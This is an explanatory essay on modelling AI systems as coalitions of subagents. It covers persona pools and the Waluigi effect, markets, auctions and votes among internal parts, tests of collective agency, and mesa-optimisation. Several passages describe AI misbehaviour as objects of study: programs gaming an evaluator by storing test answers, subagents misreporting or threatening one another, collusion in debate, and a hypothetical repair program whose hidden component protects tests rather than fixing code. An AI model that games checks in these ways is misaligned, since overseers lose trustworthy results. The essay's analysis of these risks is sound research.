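The gain in the table depends on an odd definition of welfare. If the shared favourite always happened, each member's utility would be −0.106, higher than anything in the table. A member that could choose the outcome and wanted to maximise its utility would always pick the favourite, so it would gain nothing by joining the pool. Joining helps only under the model's assumption that an agent acts by sampling from its own probabilities. That assumption is reasonable for a language model choosing its next word but poor for a subagent that plans. The definition also counts every forecast as a preference, so a component that warned that a repair would fail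 would count as wanting it to fail.

Lee and colleagues prove that any set of probabilities without zeros can be split into as many different members as you like. The model is therefore not a test for subagents, because such a split doesn't show that a network contains parts with their own aims.

Lee and colleagues also use the model to explain the "Waluigi effect", named after the villainous counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi. People have reported that training a language model to be helpful can make it easier to get the opposite behaviour from it. Lee and colleagues treat the language model as a logarithmic pool of personas. If training gives a benevolent persona more weight while the model's overall output stays close to what it was, something has to cancel that persona's extra influence. Unless other personas that pull in the benevolent direction lose weight, an antagonistic one has to gain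 some.

According to a further theorem, when the model is changed only slightly, bringing out an antagonistic persona and then suppressing it can reduce bad outputs more than strengthening the benevolent persona alone. This is because it gives the trainer another way to adjust the model.

These results are mathematical, and Lee and colleagues ran no experiments on language models. The first result relies on the output barely changing, although such training is often meant to change it. The second holds only for small changes and only if the antagonistic persona adds a useful direction that the trainer couldn't already control. Lee and colleagues caution that a "persona" is a component of their probability model and may not correspond to anything researchers could identify inside a trained network.

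## Which internal procedures let rival strategies compete while the whole acts as one?

Harsanyi's weighted sum and the Nash bargain both assume that the subagents' true utilities are known. But a subagent may do better by misreporting its utilities, so a coalition needs a decision procedure that still works when each subagent pursues its own interests. A procedure is incentive-compatible if each subagent does best by reporting its beliefs and preferences truthfully.

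Ngo cites the familiar rule that one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. If Alice cuts unevenly, Bob takes the bigger piece, so she cuts evenly. But this depends on Alice not knowing Bob's tastes. If she knows he cares only about the cherry on top, she can cut a thin slice with the cherry on it and keep the rest.

A designer can avoid such games by giving the parts no say at all.

### One judge for every candidate

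AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, searches for better computer programs. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate. In the loop described in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a language model changes some of the better programs from a stored population, and the evaluator scores the results. Only correct programs with high scores go back into the population, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026).

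If the system kept only the highest-scoring programs, near-copies of one program would soon fill the store. AlphaEvolve can avoid this by running several mostly separate populations, or by sorting programs by features such as length and keeping the best of each kind. Suppose the store has room for two programs, and two long ones score 90 and 89 while a short one scores 60. Ranking by score alone would drop the short program. It survives if the store reserves one place for long programs and one for short ones, and a later change might then raise its score above 90.

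The evaluator makes every decision, and the candidate strategies have no aims, so none has a reason to lie. But the search can still favour a program that exploits a gap in the evaluator. If the evaluator always times sorting programs on the same ten lists, a program that has stored the ten answers will get the top score. The user has to close such gaps. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that best guided it to valid solutions.

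Evolutionary search has nevertheless worked well on problems whose solutions a computer can score. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling and circuit design among AlphaEvolve's uses. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source successor that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

Many decisions have no such evaluator. Nobody can try a thousand versions of a five-year plan to see which does best, and a score for the whole plan doesn't show which steps helped. Markets offer a way to judge the parts separately.

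### Betting on what is true

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a market that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of doubt, because it requires an agent to be at least as sure of a statement's logical consequences as of the statement itself. Anyone certain of the basic rules of arithmetic should therefore already be certain of the 87,653rd digit of pi.

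In the market, now often called Garrabrant induction, each statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the agent's probability that the statement is true. The traders are programs, each with its own rule for buying and selling, and a theorem prover slowly settles which statements are true.

Suppose the market gives a 70% chance to "this program will output 0" and a 60% chance to "this program will output 1". The statements can't both be true. A trader that sells one share of each receives $1.30 and pays out at most $1, so it gains at least 30 cents without knowing what the program will output.

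The algorithm is designed to prevent such profits. Each day it works out how its pool of traders would respond to any set of prices, and chooses prices at which the pool can gain almost nothing, whatever the truth turns out to be. Once the trader in the example has enough weight in the pool, the two prices can no longer add up to much more than $1. Each trader has a budget. Profits let it place larger bets, and the algorithm shuts it out if it may have lost its whole budget.

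Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits against this market while risking only a limited loss. Many other results follow from this. For example, prices must eventually settle, because if a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying at 40 and selling at 60. In the limit, the prices also obey the laws of probability.

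Individual traders don't need to be consistent or to bet on most statements. One might bet only on digits of pi, and another only on pairs of statements that contradict each other. Competition between them still produces a single set of beliefs that becomes coherent over time.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". It uses computing power inefficiently, and its guarantees may take extremely long to take effect. It also doesn't choose actions, or even which statements are worth thinking about.

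Ngo argues that actions need a different kind of market than predictions do. A trader can profit from predicting one piece of a plan, but carrying out the plan requires control over all of it. If half of an agent's parts favor crossing a river by the bridge and half favor the ferry, choosing each turn separately could mean the agent reaches neither. An auction avoids this by giving one side control of the whole route.

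### Buying the right to act

In the 1990s the computer scientist Eric Baum developed an economy of small programs called the Hayek machine, after the economist Friedrich Hayek. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes a later version. The programs take turns owning the world, and only the owner may act. Before each turn, every program simulates its own actions and estimates how much the resulting situation would be worth. It bids that amount or all its wealth, whichever is less. The highest bidder pays the previous owner, acts, keeps any reward, and then receives the next winner's payment.

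Suppose the task is to build a stack of blocks, with a reward of 10 for finishing. One program pays 2 for the first turn and moves a block that was in the way. A second program pays the first 6 for the improved position, places the last block and collects the 10. Each program gains 4, although only the second received the reward. This payment between them divides the credit, so no central judge has to work out how much the first move contributed.

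Programs that lose too much money disappear, and wealthy ones create altered copies of themselves, so the system explores mainly by trying new programs. After training on small puzzles, the system could solve almost all stacking problems with target stacks 200 blocks high, while the competing methods could solve problems with stacks of at most 8 blocks.

Baum and Durdanovic attribute this success to three rules: everything has an owner, no program has to sell, and payments between programs neither create nor destroy money. Under these rules, as long as the other programs make only profitable deals, a new program can earn money only by increasing what the whole system receives from outside.

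John Holland's earlier classifier systems, which also used bids, didn't enforce these rules. All the programs active when a reward arrived usually shared it, so a program could profit by being active at the right moment even if it did harm. Baum and Durdanovic also broke the rules on purpose. When the programs could create money, they evolved to exploit that instead of solving the puzzles. When the researchers chose each winner at random, with higher bids getting better odds, an owner could lose a good position to a low bidder, and the system never solved problems with more than six blocks.

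*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) uses a similar auction for an agent with limited computing power that faces one decision after another. Each strategy recommends an option and promises a reward between 0 and 1. It bids that amount or its wealth, whichever is less. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and receives the actual reward.

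Suppose a program that repairs software has two strategies, and its reward is the share of faults it fixes. "Rewrite" replaces whole files and promises a reward of 0.8 but achieves 0.3. "Patch" changes single lines, promises 0.4 and achieves it. Both start with a wealth of 1.

| Round | Rewrite's bid | Patch's bid | Winner | Reward | Rewrite's wealth afterwards | Patch's wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
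| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | Rewrite | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Rewrite | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Patch | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 |

In the first round, Rewrite pays 0.8 and gets back 0.3, leaving it with 0.5. It still promises 0.8 in the second round but can bid only 0.5. By the third round it can't outbid Patch. The winning bid is also the agent's forecast of its reward, so the forecast falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and then to 0.4, which is accurate.

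Rewrite might have been unlucky, or might improve on later problems, so the agent shouldn't exclude it forever. Oesterheld and colleagues give every strategy a small allowance each round. The allowance shrinks, but slowly enough that each strategy's total grows without limit. Suppose Rewrite receives 1/t in round t. Late in the process, its balance builds up to slightly more than 0.4, it wins once and gets back 0.3, and the balance has to build up again. Between the thousandth round and the millionth, Rewrite would win about 70 times. Thompson sampling also retests doubtful hypotheses, but at random.

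Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, in the long run, such an agent doesn't overestimate its rewards on average. If an efficient strategy can identify an option that guarantees some reward, the agent also learns to earn at least that much on average. For example, an agent might repeatedly choose between a guaranteed reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to a distant binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. Under standard decision theory, it should calculate the digit, which may be impossible in practice. This agent instead learns to take the 0.6 if it can't predict the digits better than chance.

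These guarantees hold only in the limit. The agent also considers only the reward from its current decision, whereas the Hayek machine can pay a program for a step that helps later. And the agent keeps testing any strategy whose predicted reward stays above the agent's own forecast, even if a test could destroy the agent. Cohen and colleagues found the same danger in agents that never stop exploring.

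### Why bidders might understate their value

A strategy that overstates its value in this auction loses money, but one that understates it can gain. Suppose Patch expected to earn 0.6 and knew that Rewrite could bid only 0.3. It could bid 0.31, still win, and keep 0.29. The agent's forecast of its own reward would then be far too low. The auction therefore discourages overconfidence but is not fully incentive-compatible.

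One remedy is a second-price (Vickrey) auction, in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. Patch would then pay 0.3 whether it bid 0.31 or 0.6, so it would gain nothing by bidding low and might lose the turn if Rewrite had more money than expected. Bidding above 0.6 would change the result only if Rewrite also bid more than 0.6, and Patch would then pay more than the turn was worth. Patch therefore does best by bidding its true estimate of the turn's value. Oesterheld and colleagues note that their construction could use this kind of auction.

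*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) reports that other researchers have proved a stronger result for a version of the Hayek machine with second-price auctions. When no program can gain by changing only its own behaviour, the system as a whole acts optimally. But the result doesn't guarantee that learning will reach such a state, and programs can still cheat by coordinating their bids. For example, Rewrite could agree to bid nothing in return for a share of Patch's profit.

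### Voting on values

A proof eventually settles a bet on a mathematical statement, and a reward shows whether a strategy did as well as predicted. But if subagents disagree about which outcomes are good, no later observation will show which of them was right.

A system could average its subagents' opinions, but this gives each subagent a reason to exaggerate, so the reports stop reflecting what the subagents want. Suppose three subagents want to spend 20%, 30% and 70% of a budget on safety tests. If they report honestly, the average is 40%. The one that wants 70% can raise the average to 50% by reporting 100%. If the other two respond by reporting 0%, the average drops to 33%. Similarly, if an average of forecasts gives more weight to confident ones, a subagent can gain influence by overstating its confidence.

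The agent could use the middle report instead. The middle report is 30% if everyone is honest, and it stays at 30% if the third subagent reports 100%. No subagent can bring the result closer to what it wants by lying. But this works only when the options lie along a line and each subagent prefers options closer to its favourite.

Suppose instead that the agent can fix faults, add features or cut costs. One subagent ranks them in that order. A second prefers features, then costs, then faults, and a third prefers costs, then faults, then features. By two votes to one, they prefer faults to features, features to costs, and costs to faults. An agent that followed the majority on each pair would have cyclic preferences, like the academic in the dean's office.

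In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into one collective ranking while meeting three conditions. If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking must put A above B. The collective ranking of A and B must depend only on how the voters rank those two. No single voter may always get their way.

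Ngo favours a random ballot, which the philosophers Toby Newberry and Toby Ord have proposed for deciding between moral views. Each subagent names its favourite option, and the agent draws one vote at random and follows it. A subagent with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of deciding. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply, because it covers rules that always produce the same ranking from the same votes, whereas a random ballot gives each option a probability.

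A subagent acting alone has no reason to lie in a random ballot, because its vote matters only if the agent draws it, and the agent then follows it. In 1977 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that, with three or more options, only random ballots of this kind both give no voter a reason to lie and never choose an option that everyone likes less than another.

But subagents may also make deals. If the speed and safety subagents have equal votes, they can both vote for the compromise worth 8 to each instead of taking an even chance of 10 or 0.

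The same freedom to bargain also lets subagents threaten each other. Suppose the safety subagent can vote to freeze all work, which is worth 9 to it and −20 to the speed subagent. If it threatens to do this, the speed subagent's expected result without a deal falls from 5 to −5, while the safety subagent's falls only from 5 to 4.5. The speed subagent might then accept a plan worth 1 to itself and 9.5 to the safety subagent. The threat can work even though carrying it out would leave both worse off than an honest vote.

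How often the agent draws a vote also matters. If it draws at every step, it might start moving its files to a new database and then draw a vote for keeping the old one. Osband and colleagues' game-playing program had a similar problem when it changed heads at every step. The agent can avoid this by drawing once for a whole plan, but the losing subagents then have more reason to break the agreement.

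### Would bargaining lead to these procedures?

Ngo conjectures that expected utility maximisers bargaining over how to make decisions would often agree to combine a prediction market for beliefs, an auction for actions and a vote for values. The market's prices would be the coalition's beliefs and the vote results its goals, so an outsider could still describe the coalition as one agent.

The argument is that subagents can't foresee every choice they will face, so they are better off agreeing on procedures than on outcomes. They would prefer procedures in which no subagent can gain by cheating, since those are easier to trust. Critch's rule for shifting weights gives the idea some support, but nobody has proved it, and Ngo describes the work as vague and tentative.

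Procedures that each encourage honesty on their own may not do so when combined. Suppose the agent will drop a risky plan if the prediction market gives it less than a 50% chance of success, and dropping the plan is worth 3 to the safety subagent. The subagent could then gain by spending 1 on bets that push the price below 50%, even if it expects to lose that money. Subagents with their own aims would have this motive, unlike the traders in Garrabrant induction, which are programs with no stake in what the agent does.

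A different objection, from a commenter on Ngo's proposal, is that a single agent could choose to consult other agents, real or simulated, and do whatever their coalition would endorse. It would then behave like a coalition without containing one. If so, these procedures may be useful to advanced agents, but that wouldn't show that such agents are coalitions.

### An economy of language models

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the Hayek machine built from language models. The agents all use the same underlying model but have different instructions for when to bid and what to do. As in Baum's system, the winning bidder pays the agent that acted before it. Each agent also pays rent. The system rewrites the instructions of bankrupt agents to correct their mistakes, and makes altered copies of rich ones.

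Qi and colleagues tested an economy of agents on a set of financial research questions, giving most agents only one of four tools. They compared it with a single agent that had all four tools, and with versions of the economy that each lacked one part of the design.

| System | Average accuracy | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent with all the tools | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Full economy | 52.5% | 65.0% |
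| Economy without auctions | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| Economy without altered copies of rich agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| Economy without corrected versions of bankrupt agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |

Removing the auctions lowered average accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, while removing the corrected versions of bankrupt agents lowered it by 26.5 points. The benefit therefore seems to have come mostly from trying new instructions, and less from how the agents competed for control.

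The results on other tasks were mixed. On a mathematics benchmark, the economy's best run with one small model scored 57.0%, but its average of 43.9% was below the 51.9% of a single unrestricted agent. It did better at rewriting a program to reduce the cost of moving data between cloud services. Its average cost was 673, against 930 for OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. Even there, a central evaluator scored each program and set the reward, so the auction decided only which agent acted.

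The experiments also don't show whether auctions keep self-interested parts honest, because an agent can't change its bid to gain an advantage. When an agent first becomes eligible to act, it bids slightly more than the highest competing bid, and its bid then stays fixed. This guarantees that the system tries every new agent that becomes eligible, but the bid isn't an estimate of what the agent can achieve.

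Only one agent can act at a time in this economy, as in the Hayek machine. Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose dividing the world into separate goods, so that different agents could own and change different parts of it at once. The system would then have to find prices at which supply matches demand for every good, which is often computationally intractable. Their proposal assumes the system has some effective way to find these prices.

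## When can a collection of parts be treated as one agent?

Ngo expects that an outsider could describe a coalition as one agent even if the coalition makes decisions through markets, auctions and votes. Such descriptions matter for safety because several AI systems with harmless aims could together pursue an aim that none of them has. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that advanced AI agents might form "group agents", such as fully automated corporations.

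According to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), Christian List gives the most systematic recent account of what makes a group an agent, building on his earlier work with Philip Pettit. For List, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. Such states could be hard to find in a team of AI agents that exchange thousands of messages.

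*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a test based only on behaviour. A group counts as a collective agent if a simpler model that replaces the group with one rational decision-maker correctly predicts both what the group does and what it would do if someone changed its situation.

Suppose two robots each clean half of a building. They might be working together to clean all of it, or each might care only about its own half. We can find out which by removing one of them. A single agent that wanted the whole building clean would send the other robot to both halves.

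### Modelling a group at two levels

A causal model lists variables and gives a rule for how each one depends on the others. We can use it to work out what would happen if someone changed a variable or replaced a rule. In a causal game, agents choose some of the rules to maximise their utility.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. In the paper's example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time, and the mouse slips and goes the wrong way a quarter of the time, so it finds the cheese 70% of the time if it heads right and 30% if it heads left. If someone starts putting the cheese mostly on the left and the mouse learns this, it will head left instead. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent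 under this definition, because it won't adapt if the pipe gets wider.

Causal abstraction connects a detailed model to a simpler one. It needs one translation for outcomes and another for interventions, which are changes that someone makes from outside. The simpler model is valid if we get the same probabilities whether we make a change in the detailed model and translate the result, or translate the change and run the simpler model:

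P(τ(V) after y) = P(V* after ω(y))

Here V stands for the variables in the detailed model and V* for those in the simpler one. The intervention is y, τ translates outcomes, and ω translates interventions. In the robot example, y locks up one robot, and ω(y) halves the capacity of a single imaginary cleaner.

### The actor and the critic

Many reinforcement learning systems have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action, and the critic's utility rises as its squared error falls, so neither part is maximising the reward itself.

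Suppose the actor chooses which of two articles to show someone, and the reward is a click. The mild article makes the reader angry 30% of the time and the harsh one 80%. If angry readers click 90% of the time and calm ones 20%, readers click the mild article 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 20% = 41% of the time. The table also shows the results with the two click rates swapped.

| Who clicks more | Critic's prediction for the mild article | Critic's prediction for the harsh article | Actor's choice |
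|---|---|---|---|
| Angry readers | 41% | 76% | Harsh |
| Calm readers | 69% | 34% | Mild |

In both cases, the pair does what a single agent that wanted clicks would do. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for any such probabilities when there is one decision, so the single-agent model is a valid abstraction.

The result solves a puzzle that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised about reading a system's incentives from a causal diagram. If the diagram treats only the critic as an agent, the system seems to have no incentive to influence the reader's mood or the number of clicks, because the critic's only objective is to predict accurately. Kenton and colleagues had already suggested using the single-agent model instead, and the proof explains why it works.

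However, the proof assumes the critic predicts correctly for both actions, even though the critic's utility depends only on its prediction for the action taken. Suppose angry readers click more, and the critic correctly predicts 41% for the mild article but wrongly predicts 30% for the harsh one. The actor will keep choosing the mild article, and neither part can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The mistake can last forever, as it did for the agent that never tried option B. The pair therefore acts like one reward maximiser only if the actor explores enough for the critic to correct its predictions.

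### Shared goals are not enough

Agents with the same utility function do not necessarily form a single agent. Jørgensen and colleagues show this with a simple example in which two agents each choose between two options. Suppose two parts of a program each have to pick a date format. Each part gets a utility of 2 if both use the new format, 1 if both use the old one, and 0 if they use different ones.

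If each part chooses the best response to what the other is doing, they may both settle on the new format, or they may get stuck on the old one, because their utility would fall from 1 to 0 if only one of them switched. A single agent choosing for both would always pick the new format, so the single-agent model doesn't reliably predict what the pair will do.

The pair would pass the test if each part chose as though the other would respond to its choice. Each would then expect 2 from the new format and 1 from the old one, so both would choose the new one. Whether agents with a shared goal form one agent can therefore depend on how they reason about each other. Such reasoning may be easier for AI agents than for people, since an AI agent may be dealing with copies of itself or be able to inspect the other agent's parameters.

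Kenton and colleagues' method for finding agents makes the opposite mistake in an example where a robot helps a person and can learn their preferences only by watching them. The method labels the robot and the person as a single agent because they have the same utility function. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this label is wrong.

### Ruling out trivial agents

Anything can be described as maximising a utility function that gives every outcome the same value. If every outcome is worth 5, a rock maximises its utility by lying still. This description fits any possible behaviour, so it doesn't predict anything.

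Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its policy differs between at least two situations. This requirement excludes the rock, but it is weak because a system whose policy changes for any reason can meet it, even with a constant utility function. We still need to check whether the proposed utility function predicts how the policy changes.

They also prove that if every part of a group follows a fixed rule, whatever happens to the rules governing everything else, the group can't be a non-trivial agent in certain simpler models. These models preserve every distinction in the information the group acts on, and every possible change in them corresponds to a change in the detailed model.

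For example, suppose a car always brakes for people and never for plastic bags, but the simpler model records both as "obstacles". If the share of obstacles that are people rises from 10% to 90%, the car will brake for 90% of obstacles instead of 10%. In that model, the car will seem to have changed its policy, although its rule is the same.

Jørgensen and colleagues hope that results like this could help rule out collusion in debate, a safety method in which AI systems argue against each other. But this result would give limited reassurance about trained neural networks. Once training ends, a network follows a fixed rule, however sophisticated. Kenton and colleagues say such a network generally isn't an agent under their definition unless we include the training that produced it. Similarly, a thermostat won't adapt if its heater starts cooling the room, but its designers would have built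 it differently if they had known the heater would do that.

Fixed rules can produce behaviour that looks purposeful. *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* (Heins, 2026) simulates schools of fish that prefer shade but can't individually tell which way the water gets darker. Each fish swims more slowly in darker water and responds to its neighbours, so differences in speed between the fish contain information about where the shade is. Heins used these differences to calculate what the school would "believe" if it were one system.

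With 64 fish, the calculated direction closely matched the true direction towards darker water at the school's centre, scoring 0.97 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. With 256 fish, the score fell to 0.54, partly because the direction varied across such a large school. Treating the school as a single system can therefore be useful, but less so as the school grows. If shade became dangerous, both the simulated fish and the school would keep following the same rules.

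### Can a country be one agent?

Jørgensen and colleagues tried their approach on a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, in which each country votes on how much to pollute. Pollution in their own country benefits citizens up to a point, but the world's total pollution harms them. Each citizen's utility is aq − bq² − dQ², where q is their country's pollution, Q is the world's total, and a, b and d differ between citizens.

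The countries used one of three voting rules. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, citizens report their utility functions, payments make honest reporting their best strategy, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, the country chooses the middle vote. Under the random dictator rule, one citizen drawn at random decides.

The researchers then changed how much citizens valued pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. They trained a neural network on 1,000 such changes to translate each one into changes in the five countries' utility functions. They tested the five-country model on 500 new changes and compared it with a baseline that predicted no effect.

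| Voting rule | Error of the five-country model | Error of the baseline | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The VCG result mainly checks the method, because the sum of the citizens' utility functions has the same form as each citizen's function. The five-country model is therefore exact in theory, and the remaining error comes from fitting it. The model isn't guaranteed to be exact for median voting, so that result is more informative.

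Even so, the network could pass this test for almost any voting rule with predictable results. For any five pollution levels, there are five utility functions of this form that would produce them, and the network could use changes in every country when choosing each function. A stricter test would let each country's utility function depend only on its own citizens, then check whether that function predicts how the country responds to changes elsewhere.

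Under the random dictator rule, each country acts for one citizen at a time, and the citizen changes with every draw. Similarly, a coalition that used Ngo's random ballot for every decision might be hard to predict as a single agent, because each decision could serve a different member.

Another kind of test doesn't require a utility function. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, measured whether a group's behaviour contains information about its future that its members' behaviour, taken separately, does not. In the main experiments, ten language-model agents each guessed a number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 60 and everyone guesses 10, the total is too high, but if everyone then drops to 5, it is too low, so the agents need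 to respond differently from one another.

Groups with basic instructions showed strong joint patterns, but their members did little to complement one another. Giving each agent a different personality made their behaviour differ in stable ways. When Riedl also told them to think about what the others might do, their differences began to help the group reach the target. Joint patterns alone are therefore poor evidence of a common aim.

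### Describing the whole and its parts together

Jørgensen and colleagues' simpler model replaces the members of a group with the group itself. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit calls for a theory that can describe both levels at once. Kulveit wants the whole and its parts to be the same kind of mathematical object, so that the theory applies equally to a company, its departments and its employees. These objects should have something like goals, and the theory should be able to describe conflicts between levels.

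In the AXRP podcast interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), Kulveit gives the example of a cult that takes agency away from its members. The members approve of what they are doing and want what the cult wants, so comparing their utility functions with the cult's won't reveal that they have lost agency. In a family that works well, by contrast, belonging makes members more capable of pursuing their own aims.

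Kulveit argues that existing theories only partly cover how a group and its members influence each other. Theories of voting explain how members' preferences lead to a group decision, but they can't easily represent a company's wish for its employees to be more loyal. Market models allow influence in both directions, but they leave out the advice people give one another and the deals they make outside the market.

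Jørgensen and colleagues partly meet Kulveit's demands, because their theory describes groups and members as the same kind of agent. But a company's wish for loyal employees is hard to represent in either of their models, since the detailed one has no company and the simpler one has no employees. Lee and colleagues also model groups and members as the same kind of object, because pooling several probability distributions produces another distribution.

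Kulveit sees promise in active inference, which describes beliefs and goals in the same terms. In *As One and Many* (2025), Waade, Olesen and colleagues studied a population of simple active inference agents that can be described as one larger agent of the same kind. Such a match between the parts and the whole may be rare, though. *Spin glass systems as collective active inference* (2022) found an exact correspondence between specially designed agents and inference by the whole group, but the correspondence no longer held after simple changes to the agents or their interactions.

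A higher-level agent needn't be more powerful than its parts. Kulveit's example is a university's tea appreciation society, which has some agency as a group but much less than its members do. This counts against one objection to this programme, that safety depends only on whether the agent at the top has acceptable goals.

Power can also shift between levels over time. AXRP's interview describes how a company could gradually move its thinking from people to AI while still pursuing the same ends. Kulveit thinks companies and states treat people well partly because they need them, so they could treat people worse as people become less useful.

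The objection is strongest when one planner can overrule every other part, because we can then focus on the planner's goals. It is weaker for a group like the actor and critic, which together pursue clicks even though neither has that goal.

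## When does a search for strategies produce a part with its own goal?

The developers of an actor and a critic write both parts and choose each one's purpose. But when developers use training to search for strategies that score well, the search may find a strategy with its own goal, which nobody chose.

### A search that finds another search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls one version of this mesa-optimisation. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside the system. Whether something is an optimiser therefore depends on how it works, not just on what it does. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching.

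Training a neural network is a search through possible settings of its parameters. Hubinger and colleagues call this search the base optimiser, and its measure of success, such as reward, the base objective. If the network it finds also runs a search, the network is a mesa-optimiser, and whatever it searches for is its mesa-objective. Programmers directly specify only the base objective.

Training may have no need to produce a searching network. A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to be more useful when tasks vary a lot, and they illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose training can spend a total effort of P on N tasks, each of which needs a completely different policy. Effort spent on tuning habits has to be divided among the N tasks. Effort spent on building an ability to search helps with every task, because the network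 can apply the whole ability to whichever task it faces. If a search ability of x costs f(x) to build, training does best by choosing the x that maximises

(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

For example, let P be 100 and let the cost be x².

| Number of tasks | Best search ability | Effort per task with that ability | Effort per task with habits alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 100.25 | 100 |
| 4 | 2 | 26 | 25 |
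| 10 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

Almost all the effort should go into habits when there is one task, and all of it should go into search when there are 20. Real tasks have more in common than these do, so a habit learned on one often helps with another, which makes the advantage of search smaller.

Limited memory has a similar effect. To store the way through a maze with 1,000 junctions, a network has to record 1,000 turns, but a procedure that can solve any maze may take much less space. If training favours compact networks, it might find the general procedure even if it uses only one maze. A limit on computing time has the opposite effect, because following stored turns is faster than searching for a route.

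Researchers have since found planning inside networks whose designers didn't build a planner into them. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the network that suggests moves in the chess program Leela, without its usual tree search. In positions with a single best line of play, a simple probe could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity 92% of the time.

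Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network that Plays Sokoban*, studied a small network trained on box-pushing puzzles. The network solved more puzzles when it had extra computing steps, and it had learned to walk in circles in difficult positions, which gave it more steps. They could also change its later moves by editing its internal state.

Training can therefore produce something like a planner. But both networks planned to do the tasks they were trained on, so the studies don't show how often a learned planner has a different goal.

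### Goals that match during training

Suppose an agent gets a reward for reaching a door, and every door in its training mazes is red. An agent that looks for doors gets the same reward as one that looks for red things, so the reward doesn't favor either one. In a maze with blue doors and a red vase, the second agent will find its way to the vase as skilfully as it found the doors in training. Hubinger and colleagues call an agent like this pseudo-aligned, because its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not everywhere.

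More varied training can separate the two goals. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes an agent that learned to find cheese in a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner more often than anywhere else, but it could be in any position. At first the agent just moved up and left. Then it learned to head reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if possible. Later it learned to go straight to the cheese. If the cheese had always been in the corner, the reward would not have pushed the agent beyond the second stage.

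An agent can pursue the wrong thing without searching for ways to achieve it. In one video game experiment, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of collecting the coin. That could be just a habit, which tends to fail harmlessly when circumstances change, whereas a planner with the wrong goal can find new ways to achieve it.

### The whole model or one part of it?

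In these examples, the goal belongs to the whole network. Hubinger and colleagues stress that a mesa-optimiser is a network that carries out a search, not a subagent that has emerged inside the network. The two are easy to confuse but need different remedies.

A program that repairs software might have learned to aim for passing tests instead of working software. It would be a single agent with the wrong goal. Its preferences could be perfectly coherent, and no part of it would have a reason to flag the problem. Another program might aim for working software but contain a component that protects the tests. This program has an internal conflict, and its other parts may have evidence that would expose the component.

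It is harder to explain how a component like this could survive, since training adjusts the whole network to improve its score. John Wentworth's *Demons in Imperfect Search* (2020) suggests that some patterns survive because the search is imperfect. He pictures gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, as a ball rolling down a hill with many dimensions, where a lower position means a better score. The ball reacts only to the slope beneath it. Random jolts would eventually carry it over a small bump near its path and down a steep drop, but the bump grows taller as the ball rolls on. The path becomes a narrow, winding channel with high walls, and patterns last if they keep the ball inside their own walls.

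Suppose the repair program scores 80 with the component that protects the tests. It would score 60 if training weakened the component and changed nothing else, and 95 if it were completely redesigned without the component. A search that makes small changes and rejects any that lower the score will stay at 80. If other parts come to rely on the component, weakening it might reduce the score to 40, and the redesign will be even harder to reach.

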